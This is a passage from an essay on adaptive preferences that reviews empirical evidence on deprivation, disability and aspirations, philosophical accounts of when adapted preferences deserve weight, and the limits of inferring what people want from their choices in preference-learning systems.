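Kerala's rate of reported illness more than tripled between 1995 and 2014. An ageing population and more chronic disease may explain part of the rise, but it is hard to believe that Keralans became three times as ill. Srinivasan and colleagues quote an earlier lecture in which Sen said that regular use of medical services both reduces illness and makes people notice more of it.

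Sen explains Bihar the same way, by a lack of knowledge. People there take treatable symptoms for a natural state because they have little schooling and few clinics. His explanation doesn't require them to have given up wanting treatment. Someone who only lacks knowledge should want the treatment once she hears about it, as the women in Andhra Pradesh wanted clean water, but if her desires have adapted, she may still not want it.

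Medical tests support the knowledge explanation for at least some diseases. Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, compared people's reports of their own health with their diagnostic test results. Self-reports substantially understated hypertension and lung disease. Hypertension usually has no symptoms, so most people with undiagnosed hypertension had no discomfort to get used to.

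### Whether the poorest individuals complain least

Comparing whole states cannot separate the effect of deprivation from the effect of living far from a doctor. If people learn from deprivation not to complain, the worst-off individuals should report less illness than other people in the same country.

Srinivasan and colleagues describe a study in which S. V. Subramanian and co-workers used Indian national surveys from between 1995 and 2004 to test whether deprived people report less illness. People with no formal education instead had about 1.5 times the odds of reporting some illness compared with more educated people, and about 2.5 times the odds of reporting sickness in the past 15 days. Srinivasan and colleagues analysed the 2014 survey and also found that people of lower social and economic status reported more illness.

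Not all the data agree. *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently* notes that in Indian surveys wealthier people tend to report more illness than poorer people, although the poor die younger. Srinivasan and colleagues summarise a 2002 analysis which found that, within Kerala, people in the highest-spending households were 41% more likely to report illness than people in the lowest-spending ones. Education and spending are different measures of deprivation, and spending is harder to interpret because a household may spend more when somebody in it is ill.

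Even the results that go against Sen don't rule out adaptation. Uneducated people may be so much sicker than everyone else that they report more illness and still leave a lot of it out. But these results make a very strong version of the claim unlikely, namely that the worst-off get so used to their condition that they hardly complain at all.

### Asking everyone to rate the same person

Someone in Boston may take "good health" to mean being able to run for a bus, while someone in Bihar may take it to mean being able to stand up. To account for such differences, researchers describe an imaginary person and ask everyone to rate her on the scale they used for themselves. They call these descriptions anchoring vignettes.

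Suppose two women each rate their own health at 4 out of 5. Both then rate the health of Lakshmi, an imaginary woman who can walk to the well but has to rest twice on the way back. The first gives her a 4 and the second gives her a 2. Lakshmi's health is the same in both interviews, so the first woman has placed herself level with Lakshmi and the second above her. With several such vignettes, a researcher can ignore the original numbers and record only where each woman ranks herself among the imaginary people.

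Gary King, Christopher Murray and colleagues (2004) set out the method in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*. They asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in what their government did. The Chinese respondents claimed more say than the Mexicans, but the order reversed once the researchers adjusted for how each group rated the people in the vignettes.

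The method depends on two assumptions. The first is that each person uses the same scale to rate herself and Lakshmi, which would be false of a widow who is stoical about her own aches but sympathetic about other people's. The second is that everyone pictures Lakshmi's condition in roughly the same way.

In poor countries, different groups do seem to rate their health on different scales, but this seems to explain only part of how their ratings differ. *Does Reporting Heterogeneity Bias the Measurement of Health Disparities?* points out that gaps between rich and poor tend to be wider in malnutrition and mortality than in self-rated health. The researchers used vignettes in Indonesia, India and China and rejected the assumption that all groups report alike, but they judged the resulting bias in measured health gaps to be fairly small. In *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly*, Chen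 and Mahal (2010) compared older Indians' ratings of their health with objective indicators of disability and illness. They found that the region a woman lived in generally had a significant effect on how she perceived her health.

A more basic limitation of vignettes here is that adaptation may be why a person's scale differs. If a widow rates a thin, exhausted woman as healthy, the vignette shows that her standard is low. She may have learned to use the word "healthy" loosely, or she may have stopped minding exhaustion. Adjusting her rating of her own health for that standard gives a better estimate in both cases, but it doesn't show which is true or whether she wants anything to change.

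### Following people who lose something

For a famous study of adaptation, *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims: Is Happiness Relative?* (1978), Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman interviewed 22 lottery winners, 29 people paralysed in accidents, and a comparison group of 22. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 on average, the comparison group at 3.82 and the accident victims at 2.96.

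This study does not show that we get used to everything, though people often retell it as proof that we do. The winners did not differ significantly from the comparison group, but with 22 people in each group a moderate difference could easily go undetected. The accident victims were clearly less happy than the comparison group, though above the middle of the scale. Brickman and colleagues also interviewed people only after the event, so they could not measure how far anyone's happiness had fallen or recovered.

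Panel studies solve this last problem by questioning the same people year after year. Each person is compared only with herself, so stable differences in how people use the scale, such as always giving low numbers, don't affect the result. Richard Lucas's *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being* (2007) used two such panels, one German and one British, and found that life satisfaction dropped when people became disabled and recovered little in the years that followed. Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee's *Does Happiness Adapt?* (2008) found more recovery in the British panel. It estimated that people regained, on average, about half of the lost satisfaction after a moderate disability and about 30% after a severe one. Neither paper supports the idea that people typically recover completely.

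The man in case B may still be perfectly content, since some people do much better than the average. But these studies wouldn't lead one to expect everyone in his position to be content, and his preference against treatment is a separate matter.

In *Misremembering Colostomies?*, Dylan Smith and colleagues (2006) asked people how much of their remaining life they would give up to live without a colostomy, a surgical opening in the abdomen to which the bowel is redirected. Current patients would give up some of it, so they had not become indifferent to the condition. Former patients, whose colostomies had been reversed, would give up more. Either living with a colostomy had led current patients to rank it higher, or former patients remembered it as worse than it was. The title leaves the second possibility open, and a ranking alone can't settle the question.

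The evidence on poverty points firmly against adaptation, at least in feelings. Clark, d'Ambrosio and Ghislandi (2016), in *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data*, followed almost 54,000 people in Germany between 1985 and 2012. Life satisfaction fell when people were poor, and fell further the deeper the poverty. They found little sign that it recovered as a spell of poverty went on, and concluded that poverty "starts bad and stays bad". They also found no particular route into poverty that explained the lack of adaptation.

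This result is harder to dismiss than the Indian health data. If poor people gradually lowered their standards, their reported satisfaction should have drifted back up even if nothing improved. It mostly didn't, which counts against a change in either how they felt or how they used the scale, unless their circumstances kept getting worse and offset the change.

The study leaves a large gap. It followed people through spells of poverty in a rich country, where many had lived better before and could see others living better every day. The woman in case A, by contrast, never had a school. The Germans also rated their satisfaction rather than particular options, so some may have stopped wanting holidays or a better flat while remaining unhappy.

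### Experiments on options people lose or never had

Psychologists have tested rankings more directly. In *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* (1956), Jack Brehm asked women to rate household products, let them choose one of two to take home, and then asked them to rate the products again. They tended to rate the chosen product higher than before and the rejected one lower, particularly when their first ratings of the two had been close. Many similar experiments followed, and psychologists took them as evidence that people talk themselves out of wanting what they have given up.

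M. Keith Chen and Jane Risen's *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) explains a flaw in this design. Suppose a woman slightly prefers a toaster to a lamp, but rates them equally at first because she is a bit careless. She then chooses the toaster because she prefers it. When she rates them again, the toaster will on average come out ahead. The ratings have moved apart although her preferences never changed, because her choice revealed a preference that the first ratings had missed.

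Later experimenters corrected for this, for instance by comparing people who rated the products twice before choosing with people who chose between the two ratings. Maya Enisman and colleagues (2021) combined experiments without the flaw in *Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them* and still found a modest effect, so people do devalue rejected options somewhat. But the women in Brehm's experiment could have had either product, whereas a deprived person never has the chance to reject what she lacks.

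When someone else removes an option, people may want it more. Brehm called this reactance, and it is the opposite of sour grapes. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (2012), Kristin Laurin, Aaron Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons tried to work out when each response occurs. They told some participants that a restriction, such as a lower speed limit, would definitely come into force, and told others that it might not. The first group became more favourable to the restriction and the second became less favourable.

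If that pattern holds outside the laboratory, people should adapt most to limits that look permanent, and a small chance of escape may be enough to keep them wanting what they lack. This fits Elster's account fairly well, since his fox gives up on the grapes because he is sure he can't get them. It may also help explain the German results, because people who have recently been better off have some reason to think their poverty will end. But the experiments were short, and a speed limit is a much milder restriction than growing up without a school.

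A much better test of aspirations comes from villages in West Bengal. An Indian law required a third of village councils to be led by a woman, and officials picked the villages at random. For *Female Leadership Raises Aspirations and Educational Attainment for Girls* (2012), Lori Beaman, Esther Duflo and colleagues surveyed 8,453 adolescents and their parents in 495 villages. Their questions included how far the children should go in school, when they should marry and what work they should do. In general, parents were less ambitious for their daughters than for their sons, and the girls were less ambitious for themselves than the boys were.

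Where a woman had led the village council for two election cycles, the gender gap in aspirations was 25% smaller among parents and 32% smaller among adolescents. The gap in the schooling boys and girls actually received had disappeared. Because female leaders were assigned to villages at random, differences between families can't easily explain these results. Something about the girls' surroundings had been keeping their aspirations low, and their aspirations rose when those surroundings changed.

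Even this evidence may not show that desires changed. A father who says his daughter should finish school may be reporting what he wants for her or what he thinks she could manage, and a female leader might change only his view of what she could manage. Beaman and colleagues also found an effect on actual schooling, so more changed than what people said.

### How common and how complete adaptation is

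Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many deprived people have adaptive preferences, because surveys rarely record what options people had when they formed their wants.

Partial adaptation is probably common, at least after a disability and where a restriction looks final. Complete adaptation looks rare among people who have lost something. The claim that people in deprivation come to want less is most plausible for those who never had the option, but the panel studies provide the least evidence about them. Poverty alone is therefore weak evidence that a particular person has come to want less. The girls in West Bengal are the closest comparison for the woman in case A. After two terms of female leadership, about two-thirds of the gap between their aspirations and the boys' remained.

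## Deciding how much weight an adapted preference still deserves

Suppose the people who run the education programme in case A conclude that the woman's refusal is adaptive. They still have to decide how much weight to give it. They could ignore it, or they could treat it like any other preference on the grounds that circumstances shape most of what anyone wants.

How much weight an adapted preference deserves depends on what it is being used to decide. Begon (2015), in *What are Adaptive Preferences?*, separates two ways in which a preference can mislead. It is well-being adaptive if it is a poor guide to what is good for the person who has it, and justice adaptive if it is a poor guide to what people are owed. The fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour would be better off if he wanted them and got them, but nobody owes him grapes. A widow near Calcutta who goes hungry so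 that her children can eat may understand her own interests well, because she cares more about her children than about herself or will need them to look after her later. But her acceptance of hunger gives officials no reason to put widowers' health care ahead of widows'.

The woman's refusal in case A could therefore settle whether she joins a class but carry no weight when officials decide how many school places girls in her village should have. Harsanyi's fixed weights don't allow the same preference to count differently in the two decisions.

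Begon counts a preference as justice adaptive if the person formed it while lacking a minimum level of the central capabilities. She defines it this way partly to avoid a circularity in Nussbaum's account. Nussbaum hopes that people with reliable preferences will agree on the list of capabilities, but Nussbaum also counts a preference as reliable only if it is for things on the list. Begon requires only that people have had an opportunity before their rejection of it counts. The woman in case A would therefore not have a say yet, though a woman who went to school and thought it worthless would.

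### What the person would say on reflection

Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that many of the preferences philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational. A person's preferences normally give her some reason to act on them, though other considerations may outweigh it. Ordinary preferences are shaped by the options people have had. Most of us like the food we grew up with, and choose careers from among those we had some chance of entering. If being shaped by options stopped a preference from giving a reason, hardly any preference would give one. Bruckner therefore separates good adaptive preferences from bad ones by whether the person would endorse them on reflection, and holds that those she would endorse give her reasons just as other preferences do.

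In *Colburn on Covert Influences* (2011), Bruckner adds that the woman in case A should reflect on how she came to have her preference as well as on what she prefers. He also denies that a covert influence makes a preference defective, and suspects Colburn of confusing what causes a preference with what justifies it. Hidden adverts may cause a cinema audience to want ice cream, but that doesn't settle whether ice cream is worth wanting. Likewise, the closed school may explain why the woman doesn't want to study, while the farm she now runs gives her a decent reason not to.

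But people reflect using standards they learned from the same source as their preferences. If everyone told the woman as a girl that studying makes women bad mothers, she may think hard about her refusal and endorse it for that reason. Bruckner admits that not all reflection is good enough, since someone could reflect on plainly inconsistent preferences and endorse those too. He also thinks that requiring full information would be asking too much. Many possible standards lie between these two, and he says that a better account of reflection needs more work.

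He could fairly point out that everybody's standards come from somewhere. But the woman in case A has a more specific problem, because she is comparing the farm with school, which she has never tried. Her endorsement would mean a good deal more after a term there. Until then it still deserves some weight, because she knows far more about her own days than the people running the programme do.

The woman in case C is Bruckner's best example. She knows how she came to want so little, she did it on purpose, and she is glad of it. Some philosophers would say that a talented person who lowers her ambitions to avoid frustration is wasting her life. Bruckner disagrees. Even if he is wrong, the claim that she is wasting her life gives an AI assistant little reason to work against what she wants.

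### Contentment with a disability

The man in case B might pass Bruckner's test too, but Elizabeth Barnes would question why anyone suspected his preference. In 2009 she criticised how Nussbaum identifies adaptive preferences. As Barnes reads the capabilities approach, physically disabled people lack one or more basic goods, such as bodily health, so a disabled life cannot be as good as an otherwise similar life without the disability. On this reading, anyone who prefers a disabled life prefers something worse because their options are limited, so their preference is adaptive. But many disabled people say that their lives are not worse, and a philosopher who dismisses what they say as adaptive has already assumed that they are wrong.

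Barnes adds that the same reasoning could explain away a gay man's contentment with being gay, or a woman's contentment with being a woman. Many people in the 1950s thought it was common sense that being gay was worse than being straight, so she distrusts appeals to how obviously bad disability is. In *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu*, she complains that these two critics have not appreciated what is unusual about the evidence in philosophical debates on disability.

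Barnes proposes judging a preference by where it comes from. She considers it suspect if it comes from a social wrong, as a kidnap victim's loyalty to the kidnapper does, but not if it comes from a fact about the person herself, such as her sexuality. She counts disability among these facts.

Begon accepts much of this criticism but thinks it is unfair to Nussbaum, who insists that disabled people can have the whole range of central capabilities. Blind people can use their senses without using all five, and someone in a wheelchair can get around if buildings are accessible. On this reading, someone who prefers to live with a disability isn't rejecting any capability on Nussbaum's list.

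Begon also thinks that Barnes's proposal draws the line in the wrong place, because disabilities differ in how much of their harm comes from other people's behaviour. Suppose employers refuse to hire a deaf man and he comes to think that nobody needs meaningful work. Discrimination, rather than deafness itself, shaped that view, so the view should not influence what deaf people are owed. Chronic pain and severe paralysis, by contrast, take away central capabilities however well everyone behaves. Begon would not treat someone's adjustment to constant pain as evidence that other people can do without relief. She does not call that person irrational, and they may still be the best judge of how their own life should go.

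Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?*, is sympathetic to Barnes but finds her comparison with gay people weaker than it looks. Someone who believes that disability is bad for people and that being gay is not can explain away disabled people's contentment and accept gay people's without contradicting herself. Marsh also turns the charge of inconsistency against Barnes, who argues that majorities have so often been wrong about how minorities live that they should now be more willing to believe what minorities say. A hermit who has no capacity for friendship, and says he is no worse off without it, could make the same appeal, but many people who trust disabled people's testimony would hesitate to believe him.

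To judge a particular preference, it helps more to look at exactly what a disabled person is claiming. Marsh distinguishes three claims: "I value being disabled", "my disability doesn't make me worse off", and "disabled people in general are not worse off". A person's experience is excellent evidence for the first. It is weaker evidence for the second, because someone deaf from birth doesn't know what hearing would have been like. It is weakest for the third, because disabled people disagree. Ellen Painter Dollar, whose bones break very easily, has written that she does not hate her life but does hate her disability.

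The man in case B only has to be right about something close to the first claim. He says he prefers his present life to one organised around recovery. He has also lived without the disability, so he can compare better than most people, although he may never have tried the treatments he is turning down. The averages from panel studies are poor grounds for contradicting him. His assistant should stop suggesting treatments, but it should not conclude that the next patient feels the same, since she may be more like Dollar.

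### Bargains with bad options

Barnes denies that disabled people are settling for something worse. Uma Narayan writes about women who plainly do live under unfair restrictions. In a 2002 essay, she criticised two common explanations of why these women comply. One is that they are prisoners, who comply only because someone forces them, and the other is that they are dupes, who have accepted the restrictions wholesale.

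Narayan discussed women of the Pirzada community in Old Delhi who wore the veil and lived in seclusion. They resented some of what they lost as a result, including schooling and freedom of movement, but they also valued the respectability they gained. No woman acting alone could keep the parts of the custom she liked and refuse the rest. Narayan thought the women were knowingly making a bargain whose terms they had not set.

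The woman in case A may be doing the same. Nobody is threatening her, but if she goes to class the neighbours may gossip, the farm may suffer and her mother-in-law may stop looking after the children. Writing ≻ for "she prefers", her refusal shows

no school ≻ school + gossip + neglected farm + no childcare

It does not show

no school ≻ school

If a woman turns down a schooling programme, an assistant that records "does not want schooling" has inferred her attitude to education from her refusal of one particular offer. The people running the programme could test this by changing the offer, for example by holding lessons in the evening, inviting several neighbours to enrol together, or providing childcare. If she then accepts, she probably wanted an education all along, and nobody had to correct her preferences.

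Her refusal deserves full weight as a judgement about which bundle is better for her, since she has to live with the result, but it is no evidence that the bundle is fair. Khader likewise says that women who comply with sexist norms do not thereby make the norms legitimate. Harriet Baber has built a defence of preferentism on cases like these.

Narayan's account does not fit everyone. A person can bargain only if she knows what she is giving up, and a woman who has never heard of girls going to school isn't trading schooling for anything. Bargaining can also turn into adaptation, since someone who has had to accept bad terms for twenty years may no longer mind them. A good way to tell the two apart is to ask the woman what she would lose by going to class and what she loses by staying at home. If she can readily answer both, she is probably bargaining. If she cannot think of anything she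 loses by staying at home, she may have adapted, or she may not know what a class would offer her.

### Whether adaptation is what's wrong

Dale Dorsey calls adaptive preferences a red herring. He claims that if the usual examples are problematic, it cannot be because they are adaptive. He does not say whether they are problematic.

Adaptation is neither necessary nor sufficient to make a preference bad. Suppose the woman in case A has a cousin in the city who could have gone to school at any point, but refused because a fortune-teller told her that reading causes blindness. The cousin's preference isn't adaptive, since she always had the option, but if missing school is bad for the woman in the village, it is presumably just as bad for the cousin. Nussbaum also points out that most people who dreamed as children of becoming a great opera singer or basketball player adapt by giving up the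 dream, often without noticing, and that this is usually a good thing. What is wrong in case A must therefore be something other than adaptation, such as missing information, a lost capability or an injustice.

Eftekhari replies directly to Dorsey in *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences*, arguing that some adaptive preferences do contain an error of their own, because people change the meaning of the reasons behind the new preference. For example, a woman might always have believed that a good mother should be educated. Once school is out of reach, she still says this, but now uses "educated" to mean knowing how to run a house. Because she states her reason in the same words, she does not notice that she has dropped the old one. If this is right, adaptation sometimes explains the fault after all, but an outsider could detect the change only by knowing a lot about how the woman used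 to talk.

A simpler reply concedes most of what Dorsey says but treats adaptation as a sign of a possible fault rather than a fault in itself, much as doctors treat a fever as a sign of illness. If someone formed a preference while an option was closed to her, she has probably never tried that option, and someone may have denied it to her. That is a reason to look for a fault in the preference. If we find none, the preference should get its full weight back.

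That seems the right way to treat all three cases. In case A, the woman's lack of experience is a likely fault, and a trial term could correct it. In case B, the man's adaptation gave people a reason to question his preference, but his account of his life resolves that question. There was never much reason to question the preference of the woman in case C, unless someone had punished her for wanting things.

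### Talking to the person

Khader argues that someone who suspects a preference is adaptive has a reason to deliberate with the person who holds it. The suspicion does not show that the person lacks autonomy or justify deciding for her. Talking with her may reveal that she faced a forced trade-off, that she lacked information, or that the outsider was mistaken. If something does need to change, she should help decide what.

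Like Cudd, Begon disagrees with Khader about autonomy. In *Disability, rationality, and justice*, Begon holds that all adaptive preferences are non-autonomous, although only the well-being kind are irrational. But the people running the programme don't have to resolve this before they talk to the woman in case A. If she is autonomous, they owe her a conversation because the decision is hers, and if she isn't, talking with her is still a much better way to help her become autonomous than enrolling her against her will.

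The assistant could tell her that the place exists and that women her age have taken it, ask what puts her off, mention the evening lessons, offer a trial term, and then accept her answer. The man in case B has already told his assistant what he wants and asked it to stop, so raising treatment again would mean ignoring him. In case C there is nothing to discuss as long as the woman has enough to eat.

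One weakness of this approach is that the two sides of the conversation are rarely equal. An assistant may know far more than the woman, never gets tired, and can bring the subject up every morning. If she agrees only because she is tired of hearing about it, her agreement deserves less weight than her original refusal. She may also say what she thinks is expected of her, especially if she depends on the programme for other things. Khader's proposal therefore needs a limit on how often anyone asks, and the woman needs a way to end the discussion without losing the opportunity.

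### The cost of getting it wrong

A system that serves thousands of people also has to decide whom to ask. As a hypothetical example, suppose an assistant receives 1,000 requests, each from a different person, and 50 express harmful adaptive preferences while 950 express ordinary ones. A classifier, a program that sorts requests into types, correctly flags 80% of the harmful adaptive preferences and wrongly flags 10% of the ordinary ones.

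| Preference | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and adaptive | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Ordinary | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The classifier flags 135 people, and 95 of them, or about 70%, have ordinary preferences. This may seem surprising for a program that is right about 80% of one group and 90% of the other. It happens because there are nineteen times as many people with ordinary preferences, so a small share of them outnumbers a large share of the rest. In general, the chance that a flag is correct is

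P(harmful | flagged) = (0.8 × r) / (0.8 × r + 0.1 × (1 − r))

where r is the share of requests that express harmful adaptive preferences. With r at 5%, as here, the chance is about 30%. If r were 30%, it would be about 77%. The same classifier could therefore be mostly wrong in one town and mostly right in another, and a designer who doesn't know r cannot tell which.

The mistakes are also unlikely to be spread evenly. A classifier that works from people's choices will tend to flag anyone who wants less than average, including contented disabled people, nuns and the woman in case C. Suppose 100 of the 950 people with ordinary preferences are disabled, and the classifier wrongly flags 50 of them and 45 of the other 850, for the same total of 95. Disabled people would then be about a tenth of the people with ordinary preferences but more than half of the people the assistant wrongly second-guesses.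 The overall error rate would still be 10%, so this difference would be visible only if the rate were measured separately for each group.

This would be a familiar experience for the people concerned. Barnes describes the way people dismiss what disabled people say about their own lives as "testimonial injustice", the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for giving a speaker less credibility out of prejudice. In *Confessions of a Bitter Cripple*, Barnes (2015) writes that she had not expected to feel so angry when she decided to do more work on the philosophy of disability. Marsh suggests that, for many people, the worst part of being disabled might be that others believe their lives are much worse.

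Marsh makes two further arguments for trusting what disabled people say about their lives. First, the psychological processes that supposedly deceive them operate in everyone, so anyone who invokes those processes should doubt her own contentment as well. An executive who has got used to working every weekend has also adapted, but few designers would think of flagging him. Second, the risk that an act would seriously wrong someone counts against it, even if we think it probably wouldn't. Too much trust can also do harm, and Marsh mentions that an overly cheerful view of disability could lead to fewer resources for disabled people. That is a good reason to keep the resources available, but it does little to justify disbelieving the man in case B.

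How much the 95 mistakes matter depends on what the assistant does with a flag. Call the harm of overriding an ordinary preference c, and the benefit of successfully correcting a harmful one b. If the assistant overrides everyone it flags, and this works every time the classifier is right, it does more good than harm only if

40b > 95c

so b has to be about 2.4 times c. Now suppose it asks each of the 135 people a question instead. Let a question cost a twentieth as much as a wrongful override, and let half of the 40 people with harmful preferences change their minds. Asking is worthwhile if

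20b > 135 × c/20

which requires b to be only about a third of c. Asking helps half as many people in this example, but it pays off over a much wider range of cases.

Asking a needless question does little harm, mainly because the person can correct the mistake herself. A nun whom the assistant has wrongly flagged can say in ten seconds that she is happy as she is. If the assistant had overridden her, she would have had to find out what it had done, complain, and get somebody to undo it. Her answer also gives the assistant information that an override would not.

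Even a small question becomes a burden when people keep asking it. The man in case B has probably heard the same one from doctors, relatives and strangers on trains, and the assistant adds to that total even if it asks only once. A designer who assumes a burden of c/20 for everyone will underestimate the burden on the man in case B.

Asking flagged people also doesn't help the ten whom the classifier missed. The programme in case A could reach them without a classifier by telling everyone who declines a place that it will be held for them until the end of the month. This singles nobody out, and the woman could change her mind without explaining herself. The drawback is that the neighbour who wants the only place has to wait for it.

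## What a preference-learning system does with such preferences

An assistant that asks the woman in case A why she refuses may find out. Many systems never ask, and instead infer what people want from records of what they accept, click on or rate highly. Such a system has a record only of which classes the woman accepted and which she declined.

### From choices to a reward function

The usual way to interpret such a record is the same noisy-choice model that developers apply to human feedback, with β again standing for how reliable the chooser is. Suppose the programme keeps offering the woman short training courses. Let u be what a course is worth to her, and set the value of staying at home to 0. Then

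P(training) = exp(βu) / (exp(βu) + 1)

A learner runs this backwards. It counts how often she accepts and solves for u:

u = (1/β) × ln(P / (1 − P))

With β = 1, a woman who accepts half the courses values them at 0, and one who accepts 73% values them at 1. The record determines only the product β × u, so the designer has to assume a value for β.

When there are many options and few choices to go on, a learner can use Bayesian inference. It starts with a probability for each possible reward function and raises the probability of those that made the observed choice likely. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, use a rule of this form:

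P(θ | c, C) ∝ P(c | θ, C) × P(θ)

Here θ is a candidate reward function, c is the choice, and C is the set of options the learner believes the person had.

Mistakes about C can badly distort what a learner infers. Suppose a learner thinks a girl is equally likely to value school at 3 or at −1, and then sees that she stayed at home. If it assumes that the school was open to her, staying at home had a probability of 5% on the first hypothesis and 73% on the second, so the learner becomes 94% confident that she doesn't want school. If it knows that the school was closed to girls, its confidence should remain at 50%, because she would have stayed at home whether or not she wanted school.

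In a more everyday example from Freedman and colleagues, a shopper buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because she never noticed the cheaper, fuller bag beside it. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

They also ran simulations in which a robot watched a simulated person cross a small grid containing lava and inferred a reward function from the route. They gave the robot various incorrect lists of the routes the person could have taken. For every type of mistake, the median loss was zero, because the robot usually found an equally good plan. The results were worst when the best route on the list was not available to the person and the list also left out routes that were. In the most extreme cases, a robot can infer the opposite of the truth. These were toy environments, but that combination of mistakes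 is easy to imagine in case A. The school was closed to the woman, and she may have learned her letters from a cousin, which an outsider's list of options would leave out.

### A constrained choice misread

Nobody threatens the woman in case A. Suppose for a moment that someone does. She would love to train, and a course is worth 3 to her, but her family will punish her if she goes, which costs her 4. With β = 1, going is worth 3 − 4 = −1 overall, so

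P(training) = exp(−1) / (exp(−1) + 1) ≈ 27%

If she accepts 27% of the courses, a learner whose model omits the punishment will estimate that training is worth −1 to her. If the family then relents, the learner will still predict 27%, but she will accept exp(3) / (exp(3) + 1), or about 95%.

Better information corrects this. A learner that knows the punishment costs her 4 can solve u − 4 = −1 and get the right answer, 3. But it can't discover the punishment from her refusals alone. Writing k for the cost of the punishment, her record fits any pair of numbers with

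u − k = −1

Training could be worth 3 with a punishment of 4, or 10 with a punishment of 11. The net value is −1 in both cases. With a longer record, the system can estimate that net value more precisely, but it still can't work out the value of the training and the size of the punishment separately.

A similar difficulty arises when a rule, rather than a penalty, limits what someone can do. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that behaviour stops identifying the reward in the usual way once a limit binds. In its example, a person chooses between two actions and may take one of them at most three quarters of the time. Once she reaches that limit, a learner can raise the reward it assigns to that action without changing the behaviour it predicts. Similarly, if a family lets a woman attend only three of every four classes and she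 attends all three, her attendance doesn't show whether she wants the fourth a little or desperately.

Researchers have developed methods for inferring hidden constraints, but different combinations of wants and constraints can produce the same behaviour, as *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains. The methods therefore generally assume that the reward is already known, as *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) does. They are little help in case A, where the question is what the woman wants.

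*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) presents a method for learning constraints and preferences together from people who share constraints but differ in their preferences. Roughly, if people who want very different things all avoid the same option, something is probably stopping them. This could work in a village where some women want to study but none of them does. It would be less reliable where every woman has stopped wanting to study, because women avoid the classes in both villages.

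### When the preference itself has sunk

In the original case A, nobody will punish the woman for going, but after growing up without a school she has come to value training at −1.

| | Wants training but fears punishment | No longer wants training |
|---|---|---|
| What training is worth to her | 3 | −1 |
| Cost of the punishment | 4 | 0 |
| How often she accepts a course | 27% | 27% |
| Value inferred by a learner that assumes no punishment | −1 | −1 |
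| How often she accepts when nobody would punish her | 95% | 27% |

The two records are identical, but the learner's inference is wrong for the woman who fears punishment and correct for the woman who no longer wants training. Someone can correct the first inference by giving the system information about the woman's family. The second woman's refusals would still point to −1 if the learner had ten times as much data, an exact list of her options, and the right β, so if something is wrong with serving this preference, better inference can't fix it.

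The last row of the table suggests a way to find out which woman the programme is dealing with, which is to remove the penalty and see whether her choices change. This is like changing the offer to find out whether she was making a bargain. If her choices stay the same, the test doesn't show what to do.

A trial term might change her preferences. Suppose she goes, enjoys it, and comes to value training at 3. If a learner has equally many choices from before and after the term, she will have accepted 61% of the courses overall. A learner that assumes her preferences never change will then infer a value of about 0.45, which she has never held. A designer could fix this by giving recent choices more weight, but recent choices are not always better evidence. If she had wanted to go to school as a small girl and gradually given up, the same rule would give more weight to the choices she made after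 giving up.

It is also hard to tell from choice data why a preference changed. *Moral Change or Noise?*, by Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, asked people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney, and repeated some of the pairs over several sessions within about two weeks. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answer to a repeated pair between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. Some seemed to be simplifying their decision rule, while others seemed to be answering more or less at random. A designer would want to follow a change that came from reflection and ignore one that came from tiredness, but couldn't tell them apart from the choices. Two weeks is too short to observe anyone adapting to deprivation, which would be even harder to identify because it can take years.

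### Why behaviour does not identify preferences

The two women in the table are one instance of a general result. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function R, which stands for what she wants, and a planner p, which turns her wants into behaviour and includes all her biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, π, and has to find a pair for which

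p(R) = π

For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that would produce the behaviour from the reward function. This is because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour. The woman who declines every course could therefore want training more than anything else, if her planner made her decline regardless.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour doesn't help, if simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes her preferences and planner. If we take any explanation, reverse everything she wants, and reverse her planner so that she picks what she wants least, she behaves exactly as before and the program is hardly any longer. In the noisy-choice model, the reversal amounts to changing the sign of β. At β = −1, a woman who accepts 27% of the courses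 must value them at +1. Her choices don't rule this out, although nobody would believe it about her.

Other absurd explanations are among the simplest, for instance that she wants nothing and just happens to act as she does. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that any explanation we would find reasonable is longer, because it must include a lot of detail about human biases. A designer could try to build in the known biases, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that this depends on what psychologists have discovered so far.

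According to Armstrong and Mindermann, a learner needs normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, that observation can't supply. One such assumption is that β is positive. People often agree about one another's motives, and Armstrong and Mindermann think this is because we share many of these assumptions without noticing.

Looking at how someone decides can also help. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to match his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confident manner that he has the better hand. The same action serves opposite aims, but anyone who could see how she reasoned would know which aim she had. Similarly, the woman who fears punishment thinks about her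 family when she declines a course, while the woman who no longer wants training doesn't. Their refusals alone don't distinguish them, however many there are, but an honest conversation could if they are willing to talk about it.

Preferentists could use this result to reply to case A. They could say the woman really values training at 3, but her planner subtracts 4 from anything that was closed to her as a girl. This description fits her choices perfectly. On this description, her adaptation is a bias, like misjudging probabilities, and a system that enrolled her would be satisfying her real preference.

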